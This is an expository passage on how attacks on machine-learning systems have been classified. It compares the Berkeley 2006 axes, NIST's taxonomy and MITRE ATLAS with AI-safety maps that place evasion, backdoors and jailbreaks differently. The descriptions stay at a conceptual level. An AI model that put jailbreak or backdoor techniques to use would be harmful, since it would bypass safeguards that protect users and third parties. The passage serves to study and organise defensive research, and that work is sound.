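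Language models may have done more to unite the strands, because the difference between spam filters and image classifiers seems less important when researchers compare both with language models. In his 2025 lecture, Biggio contrasts "ML security" from 2004 to 2024 with the security of language models from 2024 on. He describes the whole earlier period as toy problems with a clear mathematical formulation. That description fits much research on small image changes, but not Lowd and Meek's experiments on mail from Hotmail users.

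### Classifications of attacks

The Berkeley group's three axes from 2006 have lasted better than either strand's starting date. NIST published the latest full edition of its taxonomy in March 2025 to give people who write standards and guidance a common language. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator (2026), a catalogue of AI policies, lists the taxonomy's dimensions as the type of learning method, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Two of the Berkeley axes are easy to recognise among these.

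| Axis from 2006 | Equivalent in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Influence: can the attacker change the training data? | The stage at which he attacks |
| Security violation: integrity or availability | His goal, which can now also be a breach of privacy or abuse |
| Specificity: one input or many | None at the top level |

The taxonomy's capability and knowledge dimensions come from the later threat models of Huang and colleagues and the Cagliari group. None of its dimensions separates attacks on spam filters from attacks on deep networks. Disguising the word "free" and changing pixels both count as evasion, so a reader could learn the field from the taxonomy without knowing that it had two histories.

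The categories can also show where research is missing. In Biggio and Roli's survey, the cell for attacks on availability that do not alter the training data was still empty. Biggio's 2025 version of the table lists "sponge attacks" there, which use inputs designed to make a model consume as much time or energy as possible.

Abuse fits the old axes less well. It covers attempts to make a generative model do something its developers wanted to prevent, such as writing malware. Barreno and colleagues assumed that an attack harms the people who run or use the system. But someone who jailbreaks a chatbot may be its only user, and the victim may be a stranger who receives the malware, so calling this an integrity violation would obscure who is harmed.

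MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems modelled on ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. ATLAS sorts techniques by the attacker's immediate aim, such as finding out about the target, gaining access, preparing an attack on the model or causing damage. A spammer might copy a filter by querying it, use the copy to choose his words and then send his mail. These steps would fall under several aims in ATLAS, but in the Berkeley scheme the whole campaign could be a single exploratory integrity attack.

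ATLAS is therefore better suited to a defender who wants to know where to interrupt an attack, including at steps that don't involve machine learning. But it does not divide attacks by the mathematical problem they pose, which is what a researcher comparing defences needs. Tekeste and colleagues relate academic results to ATLAS and other industrial standards, and split the old influence axis into data collection, training, evaluation and deployment.

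### Robustness in maps of AI safety

Research on AI safety has its own classifications, and they disagree about where attacks belong. Two influential ones are *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Qi, Huang and colleagues, in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), and Lin, Sun and Shroff, in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), have tried to distinguish safety from security. The table shows where each classification puts three causes of error.

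| | Ordinary changes in the data | Evasion | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* | Robustness | Related field of security | Related field of security |
| *Unsolved Problems* | Robustness | Robustness | Monitoring |
| Toner and Acharya | Robustness | Robustness | Robustness |
| Qi and colleagues; Lin and colleagues | Safety | Security | Security |

*Concrete Problems* is mainly about accidents. One of its five problems is robustness to distributional shift, as when a network trained on pictures of sunny roads has to work in fog. Papernot and colleagues published their survey in the same year and also traced most attacks to a change in the distribution, but one chosen by an attacker. These are two versions of the same mathematical problem, although it was convenient to divide them between two fields. The survey left out safety and referred readers to *Concrete Problems*, which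 treated security as a separate but closely related field.

*Unsolved Problems* brings rare events and adversaries back together in its section on robustness, and Carlini is one of its four authors. However, it discusses backdoors under monitoring, because one way to deal with a backdoor is to inspect the finished model for hidden behaviour. This grouping makes sense for someone choosing a defence, but it is less helpful for someone studying attackers, who may be able to choose between planting a backdoor and altering an input later.

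Toner and Acharya use "robustness" most broadly, to cover deliberate attacks, poisoned data and accidental failures. Of the 6,154 papers in their total, 72 percent were in the cluster that deals almost exclusively with adversarial examples, so the total could mislead readers about how much attention the other topics received. They suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems.

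Their search terms probably exaggerate the imbalance. They searched for "adversarial example", "adversarial learning" and "machine learning security", but left out "distributional shift" because researchers use it in many areas of machine learning. Some research on accidental failures may therefore be in clusters they never examined.

Tekeste and colleagues use "robustness" in almost the opposite way to *Concrete Problems*. They define it as giving correct outputs when an adversary alters the input, and they exclude natural changes in the data. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, and governance as the rules that require both robustness and safety. A claim that a network is "robust" could therefore mean that it copes with fog, with an attacker or with both, depending on the definition used.

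### Accidents and adversaries

Qi and colleagues define safety as preventing a system from harming the outside world, and security as protecting the system from malicious people. They note that the two call for different ways of estimating risk, because past failure rates help predict accidents but are a poor guide to what an attacker will do.

The distinction helps to explain a disagreement about jailbreaks. Critics point out that a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are often too naive to be useful. Qi and colleagues accept that the immediate danger may be moderate, but argue that a safeguard anyone can bypass is still a security failure, because the same safeguard may protect against something more dangerous when models improve.

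A defence can also fail at security and still improve safety. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made a classifier much better at handling common image corruptions. A table of accuracy under attack would not show this improvement.

Lin and colleagues use "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, to catch accidental errors. If noise on the line changes a letter, the checksum will probably no longer match. But an attacker, Eve, can change the message and calculate a new checksum. To stop her, Alice has to use a secret key that Eve doesn't have.

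The analogy shows why protection against accidents may not stop an attacker, but it separates the two problems too cleanly for machine learning, which has nothing quite like the secret key. Adversarial training is meant to stop attackers, but it also changes which patterns a network relies on, which can affect how it handles ordinary images. Lin and colleagues themselves say that methods that improve general robustness can benefit both safety and security.

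Intent can also be hard to determine. A sticker on a stop sign might come from an attacker or from a teenager who knows nothing about image classifiers, and a self-driving car would make the same mistake in both cases. By Lin and colleagues' definition, the first is a security failure and the second is a safety failure. The difference matters for predicting whether the failure will happen again, but the engineer fixing the network has the same problem either way. Qi and colleagues mention a similar borderline case, in which people give a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as some of Tay's users did.

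Kathrin Grosse reported at the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar that practitioners often mix up the two ideas. Public bodies also use the words "safety" and "security" inconsistently. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety risk. NIST's taxonomy has authors from both the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, which itself had "Safety" in its name until February 2025.

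These definitions can affect which research gets funded. Qi and colleagues note that the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the US defence research agency DARPA ran a separate programme on defences against deception. Under those rules, a team studying whether fog and stickers make a network misread signs for the same reason could have sought funding for the fog experiments from the first programme and for the sticker experiments from the second.
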